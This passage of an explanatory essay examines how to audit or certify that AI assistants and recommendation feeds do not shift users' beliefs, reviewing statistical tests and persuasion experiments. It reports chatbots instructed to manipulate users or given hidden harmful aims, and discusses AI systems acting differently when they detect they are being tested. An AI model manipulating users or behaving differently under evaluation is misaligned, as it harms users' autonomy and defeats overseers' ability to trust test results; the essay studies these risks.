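3. Treat each feed as a random sample from a distribution with *r* unknown parameters, and estimate those parameters from the feed.
4. Fail the system if the two estimates, θ and θ′, are too far apart:

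(θ − θ′)ᵀ I(θ) (θ − θ′) ≥ (2/m) × χ²_r(1 − ε)

Here I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely an item reveals the parameters. The term χ²_r(1 − ε) is a cutoff from the chi-squared distribution, and ε is a small probability that the auditor chooses. The auditor can repeat the steps for as many pairs of inputs as needed.

With a single parameter, the left side is the squared difference times the Fisher information. Suppose each item either favours a policy or doesn't, and the favourable share is 50% in the first feed and 60% in the second. The Fisher information is 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4, so the left side is 0.1² × 4 = 0.04. With ε = 5% and 100 items in each feed, the right side is 0.02 × 3.84 ≈ 0.077, and the system passes. With 1,000 items in each feed and the same percentages, the right side falls to 0.0077, and the system fails.

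### The "most gullible user"

For the third step, Cen and Shah use the minimum-variance unbiased estimator, which is, of the estimators that are right on average, the one that varies least from sample to sample. In the example, it is the percentage of favourable items. They describe it as the "most gullible user", a hypothetical reader whose decisions depend on the feed more than anyone else's. A stubborn reader is biased towards an existing view, and a reader who only skims the headlines is less consistent, so both respond less to what the feed contains. They prove that, for a class of simple two-way choices, the most powerful decision rule, if one exists, uses this estimator. They reason that if two feeds leave even the most gullible user's beliefs indistinguishable, other users' beliefs must be indistinguishable too.

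Calling the estimator gullible is misleading, because it behaves like an ideal statistician who concludes exactly as much as the feed supports. A truly gullible person might see 60 favourable items out of 100 and become certain that the policy is good. Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, argue instead that the hypothetical reader may be unrealistically gullible, in which case the audit would raise too many false alarms and stop users from changing their opinions slowly and naturally.

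### What does passing the audit mean?

Cen and Shah's Theorem 1 assumes that the items in each feed are independent draws from one distribution. The distributions must belong to a regular exponential family, a broad class that includes the bell curve and yes-or-no outcomes, and meet some further technical conditions. As the number of items grows without limit, the chance of failing a system that treats both inputs identically is then at most ε. If there is only one parameter, the audit is also the best of all unbiased tests at detecting a difference. (A test is unbiased if it is more likely to fail a system that treats the inputs differently than one that doesn't.)

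The theorem therefore limits how often the audit makes false accusations, but not how often it misses a real difference. A pass means only that the auditor didn't detect a difference, although Cen and Shah describe it as a guarantee that any user's decisions would be indistinguishable under the two feeds.

The gap between these two readings can be large. Suppose the algorithm's true rates of favourable items are 50% for one kind of user and 60% for the other. With 100 items in each feed, the algorithm would pass about 70% of the time. If people vote for the policy when at least 55 of their 100 items favour it, about 18% of the first kind of user would vote for it, compared with 87% of the second.

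Lowering ε makes the test easier to pass, even though it looks stricter. At ε = 1%, the cutoff for 100 items rises from 0.077 to 0.13. More varied content also makes passing easier because it lowers the Fisher information. Suppose the auditor scores each item's political slant, the scores in each feed follow a bell curve, and the two averages are 3 points apart. If the standard deviation is known to be 10 points, the left side is (3/10)² = 0.09, which is above the 0.077 cutoff, so the system fails. If it is 20 points, the left side is about 0.02, and the system passes. Cen and Shah welcome this because it rewards platforms for showing people more than one viewpoint, but the average slants are 3 points apart in both cases.

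A system that pushes everyone in the same direction can also pass the audit, because the audit compares one kind of user with another. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) addresses this by comparing each user's feed with a baseline feed, such as a chronological timeline.

An auditor can instead require evidence that the system's influence is acceptably small, as in equivalence testing. In the example with favourable items, the auditor might accept a gap of up to 5 points and pass the system only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and 5 points.

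| Items in each feed | Largest observed gap that passes Cen and Shah's audit, in points | Largest observed gap that passes the reversed test, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9 | None passes |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

When data is limited, Cen and Shah's audit passes systems with very different feeds, and with a lot of data it fails systems over differences that the auditor considers acceptable. The reversed test passes no system when data is limited, not even one with identical feeds.

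### Feeds that change over time

Huleihel and Refael drop the assumption that successive items are independent and model a feed as a Markov chain, in which the next item depends on the current one. They compare it with a reference feed, such as the one the platform would show if it kept to its agreement with users. For each possible current item, they measure the distance between the two feeds' distributions of the next item. They then take the largest distance for each user and average these over users.

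To run the test, the auditor looks at a fixed number of appearances of each item and records what came next each time. In a Markov chain, these records are independent, so the auditor can apply a test designed for independent samples to each item. The platform fails if it fails any of these tests.

The test has two thresholds. A platform passes with high probability if its average distance is below the lower threshold, and fails with high probability if it is above the upper one. In between, either result is possible. This limits both kinds of error, so a pass is evidence that the distance is below the upper threshold. (Huleihel and Refael leave out the ½ in the definition of total variation, so a distance of 2% is 0.04 on their scale.)

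They use the data-processing inequality to argue that limiting the difference between feeds also limits the difference in beliefs and actions. But they measure the difference between feeds one step at a time, and small differences can add up, as in the example of 50 exchanges. The limit on the difference in beliefs must therefore grow with the length of the feed.

Averaging over users can also hide large differences for a few of them, as Huleihel and Refael acknowledge. A platform could promote a candidate to a few people who are likely to tip an election and show everyone else the reference feed. An average distance of 2% could mean a 2% difference for everyone or completely different feeds for 2% of users. They note that the same techniques could test the most affected user instead.

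Huleihel and Refael haven't yet tried their method on real social media data, and the method would need a lot of data. For independent samples, the number their guarantee requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of distinct items. For Markov chains, it grows at least with the square of the number of items, because every item has to appear many times. If each differently worded reply from a language model counted as a separate item, no auditor could collect enough samples.

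### Comparing meaning instead of wording

An auditor of a language model therefore has to compare what the replies mean. People or another model could score each reply from 0 (strongly against a claim) to 100 (strongly for it). The auditor would then pair the assistant's replies with the baseline's so that the scores are as close as possible, and calculate the average difference, *D*. If each point of difference in score can change a user's chance of holding the belief by at most *L* percentage points, then

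effect of one exchange ≤ L × D

The original bound is the special case in which any two different replies are one unit apart and *L* is 100.

Suppose *D* is 4 points. If *L* is 0.25, one exchange can change the share of believers by at most 1 point, and if *L* is 1, by at most 4. With an equivalence margin of 2 points, the breakdown value of *L* is 0.5. *L* is a sensitivity parameter like Γ and Λ, because the replies alone don't show how strongly people respond to them. Choosing a value for *L* means making an assumption about human psychology instead of one about hidden confounding.

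Scoring also discards information. By the data-processing inequality, it can hide differences between replies but can't add any. Two replies might both score 50 even though one flatters the user or leaves out the strongest objection. If such replies affect beliefs differently, no value of *L* is large enough. An assistant trained to match the baseline's scores could still influence users in ways the scores don't measure. Cen and Shah similarly warn that a platform could make their own audit ineffective by choosing the wrong features to represent content.

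Researchers could estimate *L* by showing people replies with randomly chosen scores and measuring how their beliefs change. But this would require the surveys, with their reporting errors, that auditors hoped to avoid by looking only at output. The experiment would estimate an average response, which could support a limit on the average effect among similar users. To limit the effect on every user, *L* would have to cover the most responsive person, and experiments can show that the largest individual effect is at least a certain size but can't rule out a larger one. A value estimated from single replies to people new to an assistant may also be too low for someone who has come to trust it over months.

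## What would a certificate of no influence have to show?

A company can never show that its system's influence is exactly zero, whether it studies its users or only the system's output. At best, it can offer a certificate of no influence, which is a justified statement that, under a list of assumptions, the effect lies inside an equivalence margin.

A finding of "no significant effect" would not be enough to certify that an assistant has no influence, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. Suppose an assistant raises agreement with a claim by 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. A study with 50 people in each group would miss this effect about 83% of the time. If a non-significant result were enough, a company could improve its chances of certification by recruiting fewer people. Researchers also commonly mistake a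 non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of these claims were based on a non-significant result.

A range of possible effects that includes zero is not reassuring, because worst-case bounds on an average effect include zero for every system, however persuasive it is.

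### The whole range must fit

The other end of the range matters more. If the identified set runs from L to U and the margin is δ, the company has to show that

−δ < L and U < δ

with an allowance for sampling error at both ends. The identified set must therefore be narrower than twice the margin, and a company can often check this before it recruits anyone. Suppose the margin is 2 points on the 0–100 scale, so that the set must be less than 4 points wide. If 2% of the people in each group never answer the final question, and the analyst assumes nothing about them, each group's average is uncertain by 2 points and the effect by 4. A certificate is then impossible, whatever the other 98% answer. Most studies lose more people than this, so they would need an assumption about those who left.

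### Two one-sided tests

The two one-sided tests procedure is the usual way to allow for sampling error. Researchers first used it to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Like the reversed test for feeds, it starts from the hypothesis that the effect is too large, so a company with little evidence fails the test.

Suppose a randomised study has 2,700 people in each group and finds a difference of 0.5 points. With a standard deviation of 25, the standard error is 0.68 points. The analyst then tests each end of the margin:

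- If the true effect were −2 or lower, the result would be at least (0.5 + 2) / 0.68 = 3.7 standard errors too high, which is very unlikely.
- If the true effect were +2 or higher, it would be at least (2 − 0.5) / 0.68 = 2.2 standard errors too low, which has a probability of about 1.4%.

Both probabilities are below 5%, so the analyst can conclude that the effect lies between −2 and +2. Equivalently, the analyst can check that the 90% confidence interval, here −0.6 to +1.6, lies inside that range. With this many people, the study passes if the observed difference is smaller than about 0.9 points in either direction.

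Lakens also gives a formula for the number of people needed in each group if the true effect is zero:

n = 2 × (z_α + z_β/2)² / d²

Here *d* is the margin divided by the standard deviation, z_α is 1.645 for tests at the 5% level, and z_β/2 is 1.28 for an 80% chance of passing. A margin of 2 points gives *d* = 0.08 and *n* ≈ 2,700. If the assistant really moves people by 1 point, which is still inside the margin, the study needs about 7,700 people in each group.

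These figures assume that the assistant doesn't distort people's answers. If it might shift them by up to 1 point in either direction, the confidence interval has to fit inside a margin of 1 point instead of 2.

| Reporting bias allowed for, in points | Margin left for sampling error, in points | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2,700 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4,800 |
| 1 | 1 | 10,700 |
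| 1.5 | 0.5 | 43,000 |
| 2 | 0 | No number is enough |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because they hold only if the bias the analyst allows for is absent. If the analyst allows for 1 point of bias and the assistant actually shifts answers by half a point, an 80% chance of passing requires about 31,000 people in each group.

An allowance of 2 points isn't extreme, since the gap of 0.13 standard deviations that de Quidt and colleagues produced with weak hints would be about 3 points on this scale. The figure for beliefs could be smaller or larger, but a company that couldn't rule out a 3-point distortion would need better measurements to get a certificate with a 2-point margin, because studying more people wouldn't help.

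### Null results without randomisation

Without random assignment, hidden confounding could be masking a real effect. Suppose an observational study has two groups of equal size, one that heard the assistant argue for a claim and one that got a neutral reply, and 50% of each group believe the claim. With Λ = 1.5, the cap on hidden confounding used earlier, the share of believers could be anywhere from 42% to 58% if everyone had heard the argument, and the same range applies if everyone had received the neutral reply. The effect could therefore be as large as 17 points in either direction.

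A margin of 5 points holds only if Λ is at most 1.11, and a margin of 2 points only if Λ is at most 1.04. Sampling error would tighten both limits. Few companies could defend limits this tight. The limit of 1.22 from the earlier example of testing an assistant's memory would still allow effects of up to 9 points.

More data can make a study more misleading if the analyst ignores confounding. *An exact adaptive test with superior design sensitivity in an observational study* (2012) warns that as a sample grows, even very small hidden biases can seriously distort significance tests and confidence intervals. Suppose an assistant raised belief in a claim by 5 points but argued mostly with people who were less inclined to believe it. The people it argued with and the people it didn't could then end up with the same share of believers. A study of 100,000 users would produce a narrow confidence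 interval around zero, and an analyst who ignored the confounding would wrongly certify that the assistant had no influence.

An ordinary E-value can't certify that an AI had no influence. VanderWeele and Ding (2017) warn in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* that a low E-value shows only that the evidence for an effect is weak, not that the effect is absent. They suggest asking instead how much confounding it would take to move a result near zero to a size that matters.

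Kabata and Imai (2025), in *A sensitivity analysis for non-inferiority studies with non-randomised data*, develop this idea for medical studies that try to show that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an old one. Let κ (kappa) be the ratio between the margin and the confidence limit closest to it. Their version of the E-value is

κ + √(κ × (κ − 1))

Suppose the margin allows belief to be up to 1.1 times as common with the assistant as without it, and the upper confidence limit is 1.05. Then κ is 1.048 and the value is 1.27. If a hidden confounder were linked that strongly to both the assistant's replies and belief, the true ratio could reach the margin. Since an assistant could also make belief less common, the analyst should repeat the calculation for the lower limit and report the smaller value.

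Kabata and Imai applied the formula to four published studies and got values from 1.02 to 2.78. The highest came from a study of kidney transplants into people with HIV, which compared donors with and without HIV. Its margin allowed the rate of deaths and other serious problems to triple. With a margin of 1.5 times, the same data would have given 1.31. Kabata and Imai warn that an overly lax margin can make a conclusion look robust when it isn't.

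Rosenbaum and Silber (2009), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Equivalence and Difference in an Observational Study*, combined equivalence tests with Γ, the cap on hidden confounding for matched pairs. They used this method to study whether keeping premature babies in intensive care longer affected their later need for unplanned medical care. For each value of Γ, the analyst finds the worst-case p-value of each one-sided test. The breakdown value is the Γ at which either p-value first exceeds 5%.

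*Optimal Multilevel Matching in Clustered Observational Studies* (2014) applies this method to schools in Chile. Pupils at private schools that accept public vouchers scored only 0.027 standard deviations higher than similar pupils at public schools, and the difference wasn't significant. The study then tested three margins based on effects that earlier researchers had reported.

| Margin, in standard deviations | The same margin on the 0–100 belief scale | Approximate breakdown value of Γ |
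|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3.75 points | 1.09 |
| 0.30 | 7.5 points | 2.8 |
| 0.60 | 15 points | 9.8 |

The data and the estimate are the same in every row. It would take strong hidden confounding to hide a large effect of private schools, but very weak confounding could hide a small one. A company could truthfully report a breakdown value of 9.8 for its assistant, and readers who didn't know the margin would not know how little this meant.

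### What must the company state?

A certificate is meaningful only if readers know exactly what it covers. This table gives an example.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Baseline | A neutral assistant that discusses the same topics |
| Mental states covered | Agreement with 12 listed claims about public policy |
| Population | Adults in the UK who use the free version |
| Duration | Four weeks of use, with a final survey at the end |
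| Margin | 2 points on a 0–100 scale, for the average effect on each claim |
| Sensitivity limits | Reporting bias of up to 1 point, and no difference in belief between people who answered and people who left |
| Justification for those limits | A separate experiment on how the assistant affects people's answers, and a follow-up of people who left |

This certificate wouldn't cover how much users trust the assistant or what they want. The margin applies to the average, so the company would also need a separate limit on the share of people the assistant changes.

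Covering more beliefs makes a certificate harder to earn. If a study has an 80% chance of passing for each of the 12 claims and the results are independent, its chance of passing for all of them is 7%. Raising that to 80% would take about 5,000 people in each group instead of 2,700, even with no allowance for reporting bias. A company could avoid the need for a larger study by testing many claims and listing only the ones that passed, so it should publish the list before the study.

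Duration matters because small effects can accumulate. With no allowance for reporting bias, a one-month study of 7,700 people in each group would have an 80% chance of passing an assistant that moved people by 1 point a month. Over a year, that assistant could move them by 12 points. A one-month study could support a limit of 2 points a year only if its margin were a sixth of a point, which would require about 385,000 people in each group. A year-long study would need only 2,700 in each group, though a larger share would probably drop out.

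The sensitivity limits need the most scrutiny, because a company can make almost any result pass by assuming that the hidden distortions are small. The company should set the limits in advance and support them with evidence that doesn't depend on the conclusion.

### Who sets the margin?

Statistics can show whether an effect lies inside a margin, but not how large the margin should be. In medicine, researchers are supposed to base the margin on the known effects of past treatments and on how much benefit patients could accept losing. There is no agreed way to set a margin for influence on beliefs.

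Lakens proposes that psychologists who have no theoretical or practical reason for a particular margin use the smallest effect that their resources allow them to study. With 100 people in each group, the margin would be 0.41 standard deviations, or about 10 points on the 0–100 scale. This is reasonable advice for researchers reporting what a small study can rule out, but it would be a bad rule for certificates because a company that spent less on its study would get a wider margin.

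A company also has an interest in a wide margin, so an outside body would be a better choice to set it. That body would have to consider the topic and the number of users as well as the effect on each user. Akbulut and colleagues note that slight harm to each person may add up to large-scale harm to society. Suppose half of all voters use an assistant that moves 2% of its users from one candidate to the other. Then 1% of all voters switch, and the gap between the candidates changes by 2 points, which could decide a close election. The same effect would hardly matter for a question about a film.

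### Does the result carry over to deployment?

A study covers one version of a system, used by one group of people in one period. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between participants in the UK, the US and India, and concluded that results from one region may not apply in another.

How much this matters depends on how many users the study left out. Suppose a study shows that the average effect on the groups it covered is at most 1 point, but 10% of actual users belong to other groups. The average over all users is certain to stay within 2 points only if the average effect on those other groups is at most 11 points (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2). That 11-point limit may be easy to defend for people who just live in a different city, but not for children or people in a mental health crisis.

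Each update to the model raises the question of whether the certificate still holds. If an audit showed that conversations with the old and new versions differed by a total variation distance of at most 1%, the update could move the average belief by at most 1 further point on the 0–100 scale. But a newly trained model's wording usually differs too much for an audit to give a useful bound, so the company would need a new study.

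A system might also behave differently when it can tell from its situation that it is being tested. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study a more general version of this problem. They ask which decisions an observer can rule out for an AI agent in a new setting, after seeing its decisions and their results in a known one. They assume that the agent relies on an internal model of how its decisions affect the world, that this model is accurate in the known setting, and that the agent picks the decision it expects to best serve its goal.

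Many internal models fit the same observations but imply different choices in a new setting. The observer can rule out a decision only if some alternative is better under every model that fits. When the new setting fixes one variable at a value *z*, and the agent either achieves its goal or doesn't, the smallest possible advantage of decision *d* over decision *d′* is

P(z and success, given d) + P(z and failure, given d′) − 1

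Suppose an assistant's goal is to get users to return the next day. In tests its memory feature is on in 90% of conversations, and the company then turns it on for everyone. Memory was on and the user returned in 80% of the test conversations with honest replies, while memory was on and the user didn't return in 30% of those with manipulative replies. Since 0.8 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.1 is positive, honest replies serve this goal better under every model, and the observer can rule out manipulation in the new setting.

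If memory had been on in only 40% of the tests, neither probability could be above 0.4, so the result would always be negative. Without further assumptions, an observer can therefore rule something out only in a setting that was common in the tests. The calculation also requires the results of manipulative replies. If the assistant never manipulated anyone during testing, the observer has no such results and can't tell from the clean record what the assistant would do elsewhere.

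Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the agent knows that something has changed, but the change is unspecified, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much test data there is. This is a serious problem for certificates, because a developer may not know which features of a test a system can detect. Observing the agent in several settings or knowing more about the causal structure narrows the possibilities. But if the agent's real goal differs from the one the observer measures, and nobody knows how the two are related, the observer again can't rule out any decision from the agent's past behaviour.

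A company can avoid much of this problem by running the study during deployment. It could give the neutral assistant to a random sample of real users and choose whom to survey only after their conversations had ended. The conversations would then contain no sign of a test for the system to react to. A few thousand people in each group is a small number for a service with millions of users. The company would still have to limit the reporting bias and repeat the study after each major update.

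### What do the rules require?

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require such a certificate. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The version adopted in 2024 also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For these and for subliminal techniques, the ban concerns systems that distort what people do, not just what they believe. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 distinguish such manipulation from lawful persuasion.

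A system could therefore shift its users' beliefs by far more than 2 points without breaking this rule, for example by openly presenting good arguments. It could also break the rule while staying within the margin if it seriously harmed a few vulnerable people and didn't affect anyone else. Experiments can't test the legal standard directly because causing participants significant harm would be unethical. Akbulut and colleagues instead measured milder changes in belief and behaviour, and counted how often the model used manipulative techniques, whether or not they worked.

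The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. The version published in July 2025 has each developer define and justify its own criteria for an acceptable level of risk, so the developer sets the margin.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The threshold applies to models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. It is meant to trigger extra precautions for dangerous models and has no numerical margin, so a model below it may still considerably affect what its users believe.

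## What do experiments with current systems support?

In a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues measured how often the company's Gemini 3 Pro model changed what people said they believed. They ran nine experiments, one for each of three domains in each of three countries. For comparison, about a third of the participants read one-sided information cards instead of talking with the model. Another third talked with the model when it was instructed to promote one side without deceiving anyone, and the rest talked with it when it was instructed to use specific manipulative techniques. The chats lasted at least five exchanges, and people rated their beliefs a second time immediately afterwards.

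A belief counted as "flipped" if it moved across 50 to the side that the model or the cards promoted. It counted as "strengthened" if it started neutral or on the promoted side and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the promoted end of the scale. The odds ratios compare each AI group with the cards group.

| Outcome | Cards | AI given a side | AI told to manipulate | Odds ratios for the two AI groups |
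|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped, public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 and 2.10 |
| Flipped, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 and 3.44 |
| Flipped, health | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 and 1.42 |
| Strengthened, public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 and 1.46 |
| Strengthened, finance | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 and 4.76 |
| Strengthened, health | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 and 1.04 |

In finance, the AI flipped 62% of beliefs and the cards flipped 35%, a difference of 27 percentage points. The AI was therefore 1.8 times as likely as the cards to flip a belief, although the odds ratio of 3.05 could be misread as meaning three times as likely.

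Odds ratios also make the domains hard to compare, because the cards were far more persuasive in some than in others. When told to manipulate, the model strengthened beliefs more often in health (59%) than in finance (49%), but the odds ratio was 1.04 in health and 4.76 in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have appealed to people because they looked like reviews from a focus group. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health. So the results don't show that Gemini has less influence over health decisions than over financial ones.

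### Do the results survive the checks?

"Flipped" is the safer outcome because it depends only on which side of 50 a rating falls. "Strengthened" depends on distances along the scale, since someone who starts at 60 has to reach 80, while someone who starts at 90 has to reach only 95. Both outcomes group people whom the AI pushed away from its goal with people who didn't move, so the table can't show whether some people moved toward the goal while others moved away.

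Comparing the AI with one-sided cards should reduce demand effects. Both groups could see that the material favoured one side, so any hints about the researchers' aims should partly cancel out. If the hints still distorted the comparison as much as the weak hints in de Quidt and colleagues' experiments, by about 6.5 points for a yes-or-no outcome, the AI that was only given a side would still have flipped 8 to 21 points more beliefs than the cards in public policy, and 21 to 34 points more in finance. A distortion as large as that from their strong hints, about 30 points here, could explain either result.

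Dropout is a possible problem in finance, where the card group finished with 1,020 people and the AI groups with 1,144 and 1,145. The gap may only reflect how the researchers allocated participants, but more people may also have quit the card group. Among those who started out opposed to the promoted side, 435 finished in the card group and 504 in the group whose AI was given only a side. If these two groups started out the same size, and 69 people quit the card group who would have stayed with the AI, the Lee bounds on the effect are 21 and 37 points, so the AI still flipped more beliefs than the cards.

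The results also depend on whether researchers look at ratings or actions. In public policy and health, participants in India strengthened their beliefs less often than those in the UK and the US, but were more likely to commit to acting on their final view. People in different countries may use the rating scale differently, or differ in how readily they act on a belief.

### Did the manipulative techniques work?

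Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check every reply in the public policy chats for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was told only which side to support. In simulated conversations where the model was told to help the user decide, the rate was 1.9%.

Using these techniques more often didn't reliably flip more beliefs. In the public policy chats, the manipulative instructions made replies with these techniques more than three times as common, but the share of flipped beliefs rose only from 46% to 49%, which was not a significant difference. In the health chats, the same instructions raised the share from 41% to 55%. The researchers didn't count techniques in the health chats, so it isn't clear whether the techniques were responsible.

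Across individual chats, people whose chats contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's side, while people whose chats contained attacks on an outside group were more likely to. The experiment randomised the model's instructions but not the techniques it used with each person. If it appealed to fear mainly when someone resisted, those appeals would look less effective than they are. The counts of techniques are also uncertain, because the model that checked the chats for them was correct about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones.

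### What people did with their money

After the final rating, Akbulut and colleagues gave people chances to act on their views. In the policy task, 39% of those who had talked with an AI given only a side to argue signed a petition, compared with 34% of those who had read cards. For donations, the shares were 15% and 12%, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.98 to 1.58, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

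In finance, 60% of the same AI group staked part of a bonus on their investment strategy, compared with 52% of those who read cards. Politeness is a less likely explanation when people think their own money is at risk. But participants were betting on whatever mix of funds they had chosen, so the AI may have made them more willing to invest without making them prefer the fund it promoted.

In health, 9.9% of this AI group gave up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement, compared with 9.7% of card readers. The 90% confidence interval for this 0.2-point difference runs from −1.9 to +2.3 percentage points, so even with more than 1,000 people in each group, the result narrowly fails an equivalence test with a 2-point margin.

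### Ten points or three?

A comparison with cards does not measure the effect of the cards themselves. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared persuasive chatbots with no persuasion. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved their ratings 11.76 points towards the stance it promoted.

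Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41%) more than the message did, which implies that, relative to no persuasion, the message moved them about 7 points and the conversation about 10. The size of the conversation's effect therefore depends on whether it is compared with no persuasion or with a short text.

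The model version mattered about as much. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. With a 2-point margin, a certificate for one version wouldn't cover the other.

A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, or about 4 points if the immediate effect was 10. Politeness towards the researchers should mostly have faded by then, so this is better evidence of a real change in attitude than a rating taken straight after the chat. But some people may have remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Also, if about 4% of each group didn't return, worst-case bounds on a 4-point effect would include zero, so to conclude that the effect lasted, we would have to assume something about how the missing people would have answered.

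Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether a model becomes more persuasive when it has information about the user. Personalisation added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), which is significantly different from zero but would fall within a 1-point margin. This is only the effect of adding personalisation to a model that was already persuading people.

The experiments are less clear about why the models were persuasive. Models instructed to give facts and evidence moved people 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the instructions caused the difference. But the facts may not be the only reason, because the instructions could also have changed the length or tone of the replies. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*,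 likewise found that AI persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. In the UK experiments, however, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

### Matching a human persuader

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a UK policy before and after a text chat. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic. Relative to this group, ordinary people recruited online moved their partners by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, moved theirs by 8.3 points, and the AI moved its partners by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

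The 4.6-point gap is less open to demand effects than the 8.3 points. People in the control group had no hint about which answer the researchers might want, whereas those who talked with a debater or a persuasive AI could all see which side their partner was on. The AI's advantage also doesn't depend on distances along the scale. Across the first two experiments, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group.

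The second experiment slowed the AI to human writing speed and kept its replies to about 50 words. Its opponents were debaters who had practised against the unrestricted AI and studied what it would have said in their place. The difference in persuasion was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6), which is evidence that the two were equally persuasive to within 2 points. But the coached debaters moved people by 9.7 points. If the baseline were a skilled human persuader, an assistant could be certified as having no influence while shifting attitudes by almost 10 points.

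In the final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Donations avoid the problems of rating scales and are harder to explain as politeness towards researchers. But they are still behaviour, and someone might give money to end an awkward conversation without caring more about the charity.

### Warning people during the conversation

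Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested whether warnings protect people from a manipulative chatbot. They asked 488 people in the US to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of them began to see warnings that named its techniques and possible motives.

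Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before the chat and right after it. Those without warnings moved 15.30 points on average towards the belief the chatbot promoted, compared with 3.30 points for those with warnings. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.10 points, with a confidence interval from 7.91 to 16.28.

Smith and colleagues describe this as a 78% reduction, but the percentage is less reliable than the difference in points. Participants chose from topics on which they had given some of their lowest ratings. A very low rating is partly due to chance, so the next one tends to be higher even if nothing has influenced the person. If this rise added 3 points in both groups, the chatbot would have moved people by 12.3 points without warnings and 0.3 with them, which is a 98% reduction, but the difference would still be 12 points.

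For the same reason, 15.30 points isn't the chatbot's effect relative to no chatbot. If we also assume that the warnings could cancel the chatbot's influence but never push people the other way, the chatbot must have moved unwarned people by at least about 12 points on average. That assumption fails if people react against a chatbot once they learn that it is manipulative.

The researchers recruited 500 people and excluded 12, for reasons such as technical problems. These exclusions can't explain the result, because even if all 12 had been in the warned group and had moved 100 points towards the chatbot's aim, that group would have moved only 7.9 points on average.

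Reporting bias is a more serious concern, because people who have just learned that a chatbot is manipulating them may not want to admit that it persuaded them. An effect as large as that of the strong hints in de Quidt and colleagues' experiments would be about 15 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25, enough to account for the whole difference. The "sensitivity analyses" that Smith and colleagues report for this result are alternative regression models, such as one that adjusts for people's initial beliefs, and they don't bound how much the warnings could have changed people's answers. None of the chat experiments by Akbulut, Hackenburg, Smith and their colleagues presents its main results as bounds on a hidden belief or with a breakdown value for reporting error.

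The warnings were also unusually accurate because they came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. When the researchers used a language model to detect the techniques from the text alone, its agreement with human judges was rarely better than chance. A warning system for other companies' chatbots would first need a reliable way to detect the techniques from text.

### Influence without a persuader

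An assistant can change beliefs even if nobody has told it to persuade. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, 304 people in the US rated factual claims and opinions before and immediately after reading an AI-written response to each. The responses varied in detail and in how confident they sounded. More detail increased the shift towards the AI's position by an estimated 3.72 points, and a neutral tone increased it by an estimated 5.84 points compared with a hesitant one.

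Every participant saw every combination of detail and tone, so differences between people can't explain these results. But no group rated the claims twice without seeing a response, so the experiment measures the effect of the wording but not the total effect of reading an answer. Participants could also see their first rating on the scale when they gave the second, which may have affected how much they changed their ratings.

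In 19% of cases, people moved away from the AI's position. The figure was 12% when measured against the position participants thought the AI had taken. Some of these moves are probably random, but they are a reason to doubt the assumption that an argument never pushes anyone away from the position it supports.

The AI was always right about the factual claims, and the share of correct judgements rose from 63% to 80%. An assistant that corrects people's mistakes in this way would fail a test of no influence.

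### Feeds that seemed to change nothing

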